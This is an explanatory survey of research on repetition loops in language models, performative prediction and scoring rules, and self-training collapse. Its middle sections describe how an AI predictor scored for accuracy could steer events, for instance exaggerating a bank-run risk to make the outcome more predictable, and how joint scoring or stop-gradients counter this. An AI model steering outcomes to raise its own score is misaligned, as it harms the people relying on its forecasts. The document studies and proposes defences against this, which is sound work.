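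Copying is useful for predicting human text, which constantly returns to the same names and subjects. When Li, Lan and colleagues hid earlier occurrences of repeated words from a trained GPT-2, the probability of words tied to the subject of the text dropped noticeably, while the probability of words that repeated for grammatical reasons hardly changed. Training on log loss therefore rewards a model for learning to copy, and the same ability helps keep it in a loop.

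Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested the role of induction heads by switching them off. They identified these heads by repeating random sequences of 50 tokens and noting which heads attended most strongly to the earlier matches. They then took 100 greedily decoded texts that had become repetitive and disabled the strongest 3% of heads at the point where each repetition began, which sharply reduced repetition.

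This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the heads and observed the result. But disabling randomly chosen heads also reduced repetition somewhat, and disabling a larger share of the induction heads brought some of the repetition back. Induction heads help sustain loops, but other parts of the network probably do too.

Disabling them also made LLaMA-3.1-8B, the main model in the study, worse at recognising letter patterns from examples in its prompt. The share of patterns it identified correctly fell by 75 to 77 percentage points. A more selective intervention was to disable "repetition neurons", units elsewhere in the network that become more active once text starts to repeat. Disabling those in the last fifth of the layers cut repetition by up to 40% but again harmed pattern recognition. Disabling those in the middle layers also reduced repetition, with little effect on pattern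 recognition or translation.

Evidence about attention in reasoning models is correlational. Duan and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model attended mostly to the first and most recent tokens, a pattern they call V-shaped. As a loop continues, copies of the same text fill the recent part of the context and receive a growing share of attention. The internal states for the same token in successive copies also became almost identical. Duan and colleagues argue that this attention pattern keeps the model in the loop, but they measured the pattern without changing it. Attention to repeated text could rise partly because the context contains more of it.

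Mahaut and Franzon found signs that two different mechanisms can produce the same loop. They collected cases where Pythia-1.4B began to loop after a human-written opening. For each case, they made a second prompt containing only two copies of the looping phrase. The model repeated the same phrase after both prompts.

After the human opening, the model gave the phrase a high probability from the start. Without the opening, the probability was low in the first copy and jumped once the context contained two copies. Two attention heads promoted repetition in both settings. After a human opening, they became most active at the second repeat, which suggests that a copying mechanism may take over once there is something to copy. Most heads contributed a little to the repetition when the opening was present, whereas without it a few heads promoted repetition strongly and several suppressed it.

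Under nucleus sampling, when the prompt contained several copies of the phrase and no human-written opening, the model usually kept repeating that phrase, even at high values of p. After a human-written opening, it still tended to keep repeating, but often switched to a different phrase.

The evidence about particular heads is correlational here too, because Mahaut and Franzon estimated each head's contribution without disabling any heads. They also chose the human openings because those led to loops, and this choice may partly explain the model's early confidence. In the smallest Pythia model, the same two heads dominated in both settings, so the distinction may not hold for every model.

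### Text that never ends

A loop usually stops only when the program reaches its length limit. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov et al., 2020) proves that, without such a limit, common decoding rules can produce endless text even from a model that assigns zero total probability to endless text.

Suppose that the probability of the end token is always at least some small number ξ, as it is in networks whose internal values stay within fixed bounds. Then

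P(no end within t tokens) ≤ (1 − ξ)ᵗ

The right-hand side approaches zero as t grows. If ξ is 0.001, for example, the chance of generating more than 10,000 tokens is at most about 0.005%. Pure sampling draws from exactly these probabilities, so it always finishes eventually.

Some decoding rules discard the least likely tokens at every step. Welleck and colleagues constructed a model that always gives the end token a lower probability than every other token, though never zero. A rule that discards even one token at each step can therefore never choose the end token, and the text goes on forever. This applies to greedy decoding, beam search and top-k sampling, and also to nucleus sampling whenever the end token falls outside the nucleus.

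The theorem shows only that such a model exists. In experiments, ordinary models trained on Wikipedia text sometimes produced texts far longer than any in training when decoded with these rules.

They proposed two remedies. One is to keep the end token among the candidates in top-k and nucleus sampling, whatever its rank. The other changes the model so that the probability of ending rises with every token:

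P(end at step t) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ

Here ε is a small constant. If it is 0.001, the end token's probability exceeds one half after 693 tokens, so even greedy decoding must choose it. A follow-up, *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model* (2023), relaxes the requirement that this probability never fall.

These remedies guarantee that text ends, but it can still loop before then. They also show that a model can keep looping even when it assigns zero probability to an endless loop. The probability of the next copy may be very close to 1, but a small chance of stopping at every step makes the probability of the endless text zero. A decoding rule that discards this small chance keeps the loop going.

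### Remedies as tests of the cause

If self-reinforcement is what causes loops, removing it should remove them. Xu and colleagues tested this with a training method called DITTO. It fills the model's context with copies of a single sentence and trains the model to give each word a lower probability in every new copy. For a word in copy n, the loss is

loss = −ln(1 − | Pₙ − λ × Pₙ₋₁ |)

Pₙ is the word's probability in copy n, and Pₙ₋₁ is its probability in the previous copy. The loss is lowest when Pₙ equals λ × Pₙ₋₁. With λ at 0.5, a word whose probability starts at 0.8 should fall to 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1. Half of this additional training used the artificial repetitions and half used ordinary text.

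The researchers compared DITTO with unlikelihood training, an earlier method that lowers the probability of words that have already appeared. A fuller version also penalises repeated sequences in text the model generates. The table gives results for greedy decoding on Wikipedia text.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences | Perplexity on human text | Self-reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
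| Standard | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.7 | Present |
| Unlikelihood, words only | 28.3% | 7.4% | 27.0 | Present |
| Unlikelihood, words and sequences | 7.6% | 0.05% | 26.0 | Present |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.9% | 24.3 | Removed |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | n/a | n/a |

The fuller version of unlikelihood training nearly eliminated repeated sentences but left self-reinforcement in place. It probably stops most loops from starting, leaving few for self-reinforcement to prolong. DITTO removed self-reinforcement, but texts generated with it still had 20 times as many repeated four-word sequences as human writing, so although self-reinforcement makes loops persist, it isn't the only source of repetition.

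Human judges preferred DITTO's greedy output to that of standard training 84% of the time, and to that of the fuller unlikelihood method 65% of the time. DITTO also slightly improved perplexity, so self-reinforcement wasn't helping the model predict ordinary Wikipedia text. This doesn't settle whether self-reinforcement is an error, because the test text contained almost no repeated sentences and so hardly tested what a model should predict after one.

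Li, Lan and colleagues looked for an earlier cause in the ordinary repetition of human writing. They sorted training text by how often it repeated pairs of words, divided it into six parts, and trained a separate GPT-2 on each. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and the share of repeated pairs in their output was over ten times as high as in the training data.

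This first result is a correlation, since repetitive documents may differ from others in many ways. The researchers therefore trained a model on the full data but randomly prevented it from attending to repeated phrases. In text generated by greedy decoding from a model trained on Wikipedia, this cut the share of repeated word pairs from 47% to 10%, compared with 4% in human writing. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen words cut it only to 38%.

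The experiment is good evidence that models learn to loop partly by learning to copy from normal text. But the treatment also raised perplexity from 22 to 28, while hiding random words raised it only to 23.5, so some of the drop in repetition may have come from a generally weaker model. The higher perplexity also confirms that copying helps the model predict text, so a developer can't remove the ability without making those predictions worse.

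The same study retested DITTO and found that it reduced repeated word pairs only from 47% to 44%, whereas Xu and colleagues had found that it halved the number of repeated four-word sequences. The two studies used different models and measures, so the size of DITTO's effect remains uncertain.

Developers who can't retrain a model can apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A stricter rule, common in summarization, forbids any three-token sequence from occurring twice. Both methods can break a loop whatever its cause, so their success is weak evidence for any explanation of loops. They also penalize necessary repetition, such as a person's full name. Decoding rules that target a set level of surprise, such as Mirostat, reduce loops less directly.

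*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that removes repeated text from what the model can attend to. During generation, a key-value cache stores the information that attention needs about each earlier token. The method checks the last 256 tokens for signs of a loop, such as few distinct tokens, text that compresses unusually well, and a long run of very confident predictions. When the signs persist, it deletes the repeated passage from the cache and keeps the beginning of the prompt, some recent text from outside the loop, and a sparse sample of the text between them.

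The researchers tested LoopGuard on prompts they had designed to cause loops, a set they call LoopBench (unrelated to the LoopBench by Duan and colleagues). On long data-extraction tasks, Qwen3-1.7B looped every time under greedy decoding, but only 1.3% of the time with LoopGuard. Pruning the cache continually, without waiting for a loop, reduced the rate only to 79.8%, so the benefit came largely from choosing what text to remove and when. On a separate question-answering test, LoopGuard scored slightly higher than a model with its full cache.

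When LoopGuard deleted the copies, the model left the loop, which is causal evidence that repeated text in the context keeps a loop going. It doesn't show whether the model continues the loop because it copies mechanically or because a repeating document really is the best explanation of the text, since deleting the copies would remove the basis for either. LoopGuard had to intervene an average of 4.8 times per answer because the model often entered another loop after leaving one.

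LoopGuard cannot detect the circular rephrasing that often comes before exact repetition in reasoning models. Duan and colleagues tried to catch this earlier stage by monitoring a model's internal state after each sentence. Across eight models, their detector warned before 64% to 76% of the loops in which whole statements repeat, typically around 40 sentences in advance. It also gave false alarms for 24% to 34% of answers that never looped.

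## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A repetition loop persists because each prediction adds to the text the next one depends on. Economists studied similar feedback long before language models existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast with enough authority changes what people do and so changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this problem from Morgenstern to modern machine learning.

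A performative prediction is one that changes the outcome it is about, which can make the prediction more accurate or less accurate. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and congest it.

### Forecasts that remain true once published

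Morgenstern's conclusion turned out to be too pessimistic. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be accurate even though it influences the outcome. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p, and the event then happens with probability f(p). The forecast is a fixed point if

f(p) = p

If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point. On a graph of f(p) against p, the curve starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point, the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

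If f has a sudden jump, it may have no fixed point. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. For one type of patient, the true chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast for these patients can be correct, because any forecast over 70% leads to extra care, which lowers the chance to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%.

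A forecaster can avoid this problem by randomising. Juan Carlos Perdomo proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) that a forecaster can always learn calibrated forecasts, which match the outcomes on average, including within any groups of cases the forecaster chooses to check. The proof works even if f jumps and the forecaster doesn't know f.

In the hospital example, the forecaster could give 71% of these patients a forecast of exactly 70% and the rest a forecast just above that. The larger group receives no extra care and 90% of them die, while the smaller group receives it and 20% die. About 70% die overall, so the forecasts are accurate on average, but most of the deaths were avoidable. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor test of whether a forecast was worth publishing.

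### Optimal and stable forecasts

Whether a forecaster has any reason to choose a fixed point depends on how the forecasts are scored. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied this question in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) because some researchers have proposed building advanced AI systems that only make predictions, hoping they would be safer than systems that pursue goals.

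A scoring rule gives a forecast a score once the outcome is known. Let S(p, q) be the expected score of a forecast p when the true probability is q. The rule is proper if an honest forecast does at least as well as any other:

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q

A scoring rule is strictly proper if every dishonest forecast has a worse expected score than the honest one. Log loss is strictly proper. The log score is log loss with the sign reversed, so a higher score is better.

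Strictly proper rules reward honesty only if the forecast has no effect on q. When it does have an effect, q becomes f(p), and there are two different ways for a forecast to be the best:

performatively optimal: p maximises S(p, f(p))

performatively stable: p* maximises S(p, f(p*)) over all p

A forecast is optimal if it has the highest expected score when every forecast is judged on the outcomes it would cause. A forecast is stable if no other forecast would have a higher expected score on the outcomes it caused. A stable forecast may not be optimal, because a different forecast might have caused outcomes that were easier to predict. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best forecast for outcomes that occur with probability f(p*) is f(p*), so the forecast p* is stable exactly when it is a fixed point of f, meaning f(p*) = p*.

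Machine learning researchers apply these definitions to whole models, and the data can change in more ways. A bank's model of default risk, for example, might affect customers' payment habits as well as whether they default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and concludes that in general neither optimality nor stability implies the other, although under certain assumptions a stable model is close to optimal.

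Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. A developer can deploy a model, train a new one on the data collected afterward, and see whether it does better on those data than the model in use. To check that a model is optimal, the developer would need to know how every other model would have performed on the data its own deployment would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because a developer will never find a reason to replace a stable model in the data it produces.

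### Why accuracy scores favour predictable outcomes

With the log score, the expected score of a performative forecast splits into two parts:

S(p, f(p)) = −H(f(p)) − D(f(p), p)

H is the entropy of the outcome. D is the penalty for inaccuracy, which is zero when p equals f(p) and positive otherwise. A forecaster with no influence on events can raise the score only by reducing D, but one with influence can also reduce H by making the outcome more predictable.

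At a fixed point, D is zero, so the expected score is minus the entropy of the outcome. Two perfectly accurate forecasts can therefore have different expected scores.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast probability of a run is p, the actual probability is

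f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The subtracted product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points.

| Probability of a run | Entropy (nats) | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

All three forecasts are exactly right, but the expected loss at 0.6 is about twice as large as at the others. The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same score because the outcome is just as predictable when the chance of a run is 90% as when it is 10%. The log score therefore doesn't distinguish a fairly safe bank from one that will almost certainly fail, although the difference matters a great deal to customers.

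Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a fixed point lies between others, at least one of the others scores better under any strictly proper rule, so the low score at 0.6 is not specific to the log score. A different rule might break the tie between 0.1 and 0.9, but not necessarily in favour of the safer bank.

### Drifting towards a predictable outcome

Outcomes can also become more predictable when nobody is trying to raise a score. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks, and replaces each forecast with the rate of runs that followed the previous one. This is a simple form of repeated retraining, in which a developer repeatedly fits a model to the data that appeared after its last version was deployed. Starting the bank-run forecast at 0.5 and at 0.7 gives these results:

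| Updates | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |
| 15 | 0.100 | 0.898 |

A forecast of 0.5 is slightly too high, since only 47.6% of banks then suffer a run. Lowering the forecast to 0.476 reassures some depositors, so the rate falls further, and after 15 updates it settles at about 0.1. A forecast of 0.7 is slightly too low, and repeatedly raising it to match the observed rate frightens more depositors until nearly 90% of banks suffer a run. Although every update matches the forecast to the latest rate, a small difference in the starting forecast determines whether most banks suffer a run.

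The slope of f explains the drift. When a forecast is close to a fixed point, each update multiplies its distance from that point by about the slope there. The slope is 0.4 at the fixed point of 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so small errors shrink. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so small errors grow by more than a fifth with each update. The newspaper could keep publishing a forecast of 0.6 only if its first forecast were exactly 0.6 and nothing ever disturbed it.

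(A forecast of 0.6 is still performatively stable under the definition above, because no other forecast would score better on the outcomes it causes. The term doesn't mean that retraining will return to the forecast after a disturbance.)

The drift towards predictability depends on the shape of f. Suppose instead that f(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p, so depositors react less strongly to the forecast. The only fixed point is 0.5, where the outcome is least predictable, and each update halves the distance to it. A forecast that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.55, so the same updating procedure now makes the outcome harder to predict.

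Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a more general condition for retraining to settle down. It has three quantities: ε is how much the data change when the model's parameters change, β is how strongly the gradient of the loss responds to a change in the data, and γ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and after k rounds of retraining

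distance from the stable model ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ × starting distance

If εβ/γ is 0.5, for example, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of about a thousand. The theorem assumes that people react to a given model in the same way each time, and that the loss has a well-behaved curve, which is rarely true of large neural networks. It also doesn't establish whether the stable model's outcomes will be predictable.

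Outcomes can be as unpredictable as possible even when forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Suppose that an event always happens as often as forecast, so that f(p) = p and every forecast is a fixed point. A forecaster who always says 100% is then never wrong. One who always says 50% is also perfectly calibrated but has the worst possible expected score. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass every calibration test in a very broad class and still explain none of the variation in the outcomes and have the worst expected accuracy of any available forecast.

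### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate

A forecaster who accounts for the forecast's influence can score better than at any of the three fixed points in the bank example. Suppose the newspaper raises its forecast from 0.9 to 0.91. The actual probability of a run rises to 0.906, so the forecast is slightly wrong. But the outcome has become more predictable, and the expected score improves from −0.325 to −0.311, even after a penalty of about 0.0001 for the inaccuracy.

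The forecast with the highest expected score is about 0.973, at which the actual probability of a run is 0.937. Its expected score is −0.252, made up of −0.234 for the entropy of the outcome and −0.018 for inaccuracy. To earn it, the newspaper would have to exaggerate the danger and make a run even more likely. The best forecast that understates the danger is about 0.055, which makes the bank slightly safer but scores only −0.301, because forecasts can't push the probability of a run as close to 0 as they can to 1.

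Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between learning, which means fitting current conditions better, and steering, which means changing the conditions. If the newspaper switched its forecast from 0.6 to 0.9, the new forecast would score −0.98 on the outcomes seen so far, compared with −0.67 for the old one. But depositors would react to the switch, and the new forecast would score −0.33 on the resulting outcomes, an improvement that comes entirely from steering.

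Calculus shows why a fixed point is rarely optimal. For two outcomes and the log score, the rate at which the expected score changes with the forecast is

(f(p) − p) / (p(1 − p)) + f′(p) × ln(p / (1 − p))

where f′(p) is the slope of f. The term before the plus sign rewards accuracy, and it is zero at every fixed point. The term after it rewards making the outcome more predictable. At an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 the whole expression must be zero, since otherwise a small change would improve the score. A fixed point can therefore be optimal only if p is exactly 0.5, which makes the logarithm zero, or if the slope of f is exactly zero, which means that a small change in the forecast has no influence.

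Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, if f is a randomly chosen smooth function, an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of also being a fixed point. The theorem covers any number of outcomes and any strictly proper scoring rule that is smooth enough. It does not cover forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, which get a perfect log score if they come true.

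The best forecast's error is limited if the forecast has little influence, though the theorem alone doesn't determine how large the error will be. For two outcomes and the log score, the paper's bound implies an error of at most about 0.22 times the steepest slope of f. If the slope never exceeds 0.1, the best forecast is off by at most about 2 percentage points. In simulations with five outcomes, 948 randomly generated functions and a different scoring rule, the average distance between the best forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. The functions were simple and linear, so this figure is only a rough guide to real forecasts.

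A nearly accurate forecast can still have a large effect on what happens. Oesterheld and colleagues sketch a function for an event's actual probability given a forecast p, which can be written as f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p for forecasts up to 0.8, and 0.8 for anything higher. Its only fixed point is 0.8, which has an expected log score of −0.50. A forecast of 1% leads to an actual probability of 3.4% and a score of −0.16. That forecast is off by less than 3 percentage points, but it makes the event rare instead of common. Repeated retraining from 1% would slowly raise the forecast to 0.8, where the outcome is much less predictable.

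Changing the scoring rule helps only in special cases. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the best forecast's error as small as one likes, provided that f isn't too steep. These rules make accuracy far more important at some probabilities than at others, so a human expert might gain millions of dollars from accuracy near a forecast of two thirds but only a few cents near one half. When there are several fixed points, the rules still favour one end of the range. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f of a given steepness.

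### Training that ignores its own influence

One way to avoid steering may be to keep the accuracy term in the formula for the change in expected score and drop the influence term. Training then no longer pushes a forecast away from a fixed point. Machine-learning software can drop the influence term by applying a stop-gradient to f(p), the probability that results from the forecast. The stop-gradient makes the software treat f(p) as a constant when it calculates how to adjust the model.

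In the bank example, training with and without a stop-gradient uses the same scoring rule and starts from the same forecast of 0.55, where the accuracy term is −0.05 and the influence term is +0.25. With a stop-gradient, training lowers the forecast in small steps until it reaches 0.1, and the bank is fairly safe. Without one, the terms add up to +0.20, so training raises the forecast until it reaches 0.973, and a run is almost certain.

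The safe result was partly luck, because training with a stop-gradient from 0.65 would have ended at 0.9. The procedure is not biased toward any particular fixed point, so which one it reaches depends on the starting point and other details. Oesterheld and colleagues still think such a predictor would probably be safer than one optimized for the highest score, because its forecasts would be accurate and it would not select an outcome for being predictable. People could then try to use it only when there is a single fixed point and that outcome is acceptable.

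Ordinary training often has the effect of a stop-gradient without anyone adding one. When a model makes a forecast, observes what happens, and adjusts its parameters to give that outcome a higher probability, the calculation doesn't account for whether a different forecast would have changed the outcome. On average this is the same as using a stop-gradient, so under suitable conditions the model settles on a fixed point. Training only on historical data, as in pretraining, doesn't directly reward influencing outcomes either.

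Other methods do reward influence. A developer can have a model try different forecasts and reinforce those that score well, much as some later stages of language model training reinforce a model's own outputs. Each score then includes the forecast's effect on the outcome, so training moves towards the performative optimum. Influence can also be rewarded less obviously when a developer tries many learning procedures and keeps the one with the best total score. This selection favours procedures that successfully steer outcomes, even if each one uses a stop-gradient.

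Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor might come to exploit its influence without being deliberately trained to. It might search through possible forecasts and choose one by its expected score. Developers or markets might select the highest-scoring predictors from a large group. A model trained on historical data might generalise in an unexpected way once its forecasts begin to affect events. Developers might build powerful models without using gradients. These are possibilities, not observed failures, but they show that a stop-gradient during training doesn't guarantee how the finished model will behave.

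Deliberately seeking the optimum is difficult anyway. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that it usually requires exploring how the world would respond to many different models, even when the response is smooth, whereas repeated retraining can often find a stable model quickly. Researchers who want the lowest possible loss prefer the optimum, but Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the fixed point because they want forecasts that people can rely on. A forecaster at the optimum may have lowered its loss by changing the world.

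### Scoring several predictors against each other

One way to reduce a forecast's influence is to ask what would happen under each possible response. A hospital could ask for a patient's chance of dying with extra care and without it, then decide whether to give the extra care. Each forecast assumes a particular decision, so influencing the decision doesn't change the outcome it predicts.

The predictor can still influence which decision the hospital makes. Hudson repeats an example from earlier research in which a decision maker wants a good result and can take one of two actions. The true chance of a good result is 50% with action A and 25% with action B. If the predictor is honest, the decision maker chooses A, and the predictor's expected log score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the predictor claims that A has only a 20% chance but forecasts B honestly, the decision maker chooses B, and the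 expected score rises to −0.56. The false forecast for A is never tested because A isn't chosen, and the predictor scores better because the result of B is easier to predict.

That earlier research proved that no scoring rule for a single predictor can always prevent this if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and score them against each other. With two, each receives its own score minus the other's:

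joint score of predictor 1 = S(p₁, q) − S(p₂, q)

Both predictors are scored on the same outcome, so its entropy cancels out and only the difference between their errors remains. Making the outcome more predictable would help both equally.

The decision maker also needs a suitable rule for combining the forecasts, such as considering only the more favourable forecast for each action. Suppose predictor 1 again claims that A has a 20% chance of a good result, while predictor 2 honestly says 50%. The decision maker uses the 50% forecast and chooses A. Predictor 1 has an expected score of −0.92 and predictor 2 has −0.69, so predictor 1's joint score is −0.22. If predictor 1 instead exaggerates B's chance to 60%, the decision maker chooses B, and predictor 1's joint score is −0.25.

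Hudson proves that when the predictors all know the true probabilities, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no predictor could do better by changing only its own forecasts. The forecasts for that action are also honest. Forecasts for the other actions may still be inaccurate, although a decision maker willing to choose at random among several acceptable actions can give the predictors an incentive to forecast those honestly too. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those based on this kind of zero-sum competition can produce this result, so developers are unlikely to arrive at it by accident.

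To test the method, Hudson trained models in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. The training deliberately included the effect of each forecast on the decision. Models scored in the usual way became the most accurate about the chosen actions, because they learned to influence the choice towards actions with predictable results. Their accuracy across all actions rose, then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results both kept improving.

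Joint scoring also helped remove steering that a model had already learned. Hudson ran the same model twice with different parts of its network randomly switched off, then scored the two slightly different forecasts against each other. This reduced steering faster and further than blocking the gradient through the decision. Hudson suggests that the disagreement helped because the more accurate forecast gained from having its action chosen.

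The environment was small and artificial, and real predictors often have different information. The list of actions must also be detailed enough to leave a forecast little room to influence the outcome. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but doesn't say what they would order. A forecast that they won't enjoy the meal could lead them to order something cheap, which would make the forecast more likely to come true.

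## Training that rewards a model for being predictable to itself

Decoding can send a model into a repetition loop, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model would respond to the same prompt with the same probabilities afterward. Training the model on text it has generated does change the parameters, so the effect can last. Whether this training makes the model more predictable depends mainly on how developers choose or reward the text.

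### Retraining on unfiltered samples

Suppose a model can continue a prompt in two ways, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It generates continuations by pure sampling, and ordinary training then lowers its log loss on them. Each sample of A raises the score of A relative to B in proportion to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and each sample of B lowers it in proportion to 0.7. The average push is

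0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

The model already predicts its own samples as well as possible, so on average it stays at 70/30.

This calculation undermines an argument once posted on an AI safety forum. The argument was that a powerful predictor would learn that its forecasts affect events and, if several forecasts could each come true, would give the one that was easiest to get right. For example, if two coworkers who distrust each other consulted the predictor, forecasting either a quarrel or a reconciliation could make it happen.

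The author later retracted the argument. If the model assigns a 70% probability to a quarrel and 30% to a reconciliation, its training data will contain the same mixture. Even if the details of a reconciliation are easier to predict, training only improves the model's predictions within each outcome and does not make reconciliations more common. The author still expected some bias towards outcomes that are simpler to learn. A commenter noted that the original argument applies to training that tries many parameter settings and keeps the best-scoring one.

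Even when the average push is zero, chance can still move the model. With 100 samples, the share of A has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, and each round starts from where the last one ended. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves that, for a model that learns only word frequencies, this process is the same as genetic drift, in which a finite population loses rare gene variants by chance. If each round uses only new samples, one continuation eventually disappears. Because the expected share never changes, A survives 70% of the time and B 30%.

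Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, measures variety as the probability that two random draws differ, which is 1 − 0.7² − 0.3² = 0.42 in this example. After t rounds of n samples each,

expected variety = starting variety × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With 100 samples a round, variety halves in about 69 rounds, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. With 10,000 samples, it takes about 6,900 rounds.

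Rare words are the most likely to disappear. A word that makes up one token in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 1,000 tokens. If it is absent and the model gives unseen words no probability, the model can never produce that word again.

Fresh human data can replace what drift removes. Gilestro shows that the number of real samples in each round matters more than their share of the training set, as long as they are a small minority. One real sample a round preserves about two thirds of the original variety, and ten preserve about 95%. But preserving a particular item that appears once in 10,000 real samples takes roughly 10,000 of them every round. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) found that keeping all the earlier training text also prevents collapse in a simple model based on three-word sequences.

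### Retraining on sharpened samples

Developers often generate training text at a temperature below 1, and training on that text shifts the model toward continuations that were already more likely. For example, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two continuations. If the model learns the resulting distribution exactly and generates the next batch at the same temperature, the odds are squared again.

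| Rounds | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 2 | 5.1 | 84% |
| 3 | 25.6 | 96% |
| 4 | 657 | 99.8% |

Three rounds turn a modest preference into near certainty, even with unlimited samples. At a temperature of 0.8, the same change takes between nine and ten rounds. Unlike drift, sharpening always favours the continuation that is already most likely.

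Cutting off improbable tokens has a more limited effect. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 leaves three words, with new probabilities of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. Reaching 0.9 still takes all three, so later rounds remove no more words.

In an early experiment, Herel and Mikolov (2024, *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*) repeatedly had GPT-2 generate a short text and then trained it on that text. They sampled each token from the 500 most probable, at a temperature of 0.8. The first sample was a rambling but varied passage about entrepreneurs. At iteration 50, the model restated a claim about the number of American cannabis users, and by iteration 100 it was repeating a sentence about a software release with small changes. The run ended at iteration 133, when the output had collapsed into repetition.

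The model's loss on its own text fell almost to zero, while its loss on Wikipedia text rose. Higher learning rates and larger models led to faster collapse. The experiment doesn't separate sharpening from drift, and drift would have been severe because each update used a single text.

Some networks sharpen their training data even without a lower temperature. Gilestro repeatedly trained an image generator on its own output, and within 15 rounds it went from producing thirty kinds of image to producing one. When about 10% of the training data was real, it kept all thirty. Small text generators had the opposite bias. They gave some probability to sequences they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than they would have from drift alone.

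People can also sharpen a model's distribution by choosing which of its outputs to keep for training. Suppose a model produces A and B equally often, and users who see one of each choose A 60% of the time. If users are shown two random samples, both are A 25% of the time and the two differ 50% of the time, so A makes up 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 55% of the chosen texts. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which users also come to prefer what the model shows them. If the model trains only on the chosen outputs, any item with a large enough early advantage can take over completely. If every round includes enough real data, the system instead settles on the same mixture whatever its starting point.

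One round of self-training need not harm a model. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) reports that a model wrote better code after training on its own solutions, without any check that they worked. The researchers chose the temperature and cutoffs for generating the solutions, and one solution per problem was enough. A single round can concentrate probability on good code without eliminating everything else.

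### Confidence as a reward

Reinforcement learning can favour predictable text more directly. The model generates several answers, a rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more probable. For the 70/30 example, multiplying each sample's push by its reward gives an average of

0.7 × 0.3 × r(A) − 0.3 × 0.7 × r(B) = 0.21 × (r(A) − r(B))

If both answers receive the same reward, the average push towards A is zero, as in unfiltered retraining. If the reward is the log-probability of the answer, A receives −0.36 and B receives −1.20, so the average push towards A is 0.18. Training then makes A more probable because it was already more probable than B. A reward for correct answers would favour B if B were right.

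Researchers began testing such rewards because correct answers are expensive to collect and may not exist for the hardest problems. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used low entropy as the only reward and reported gains in mathematics and science for several families of models. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded self-certainty, which measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) rewarded answers that matched the most common one among 32 attempts.

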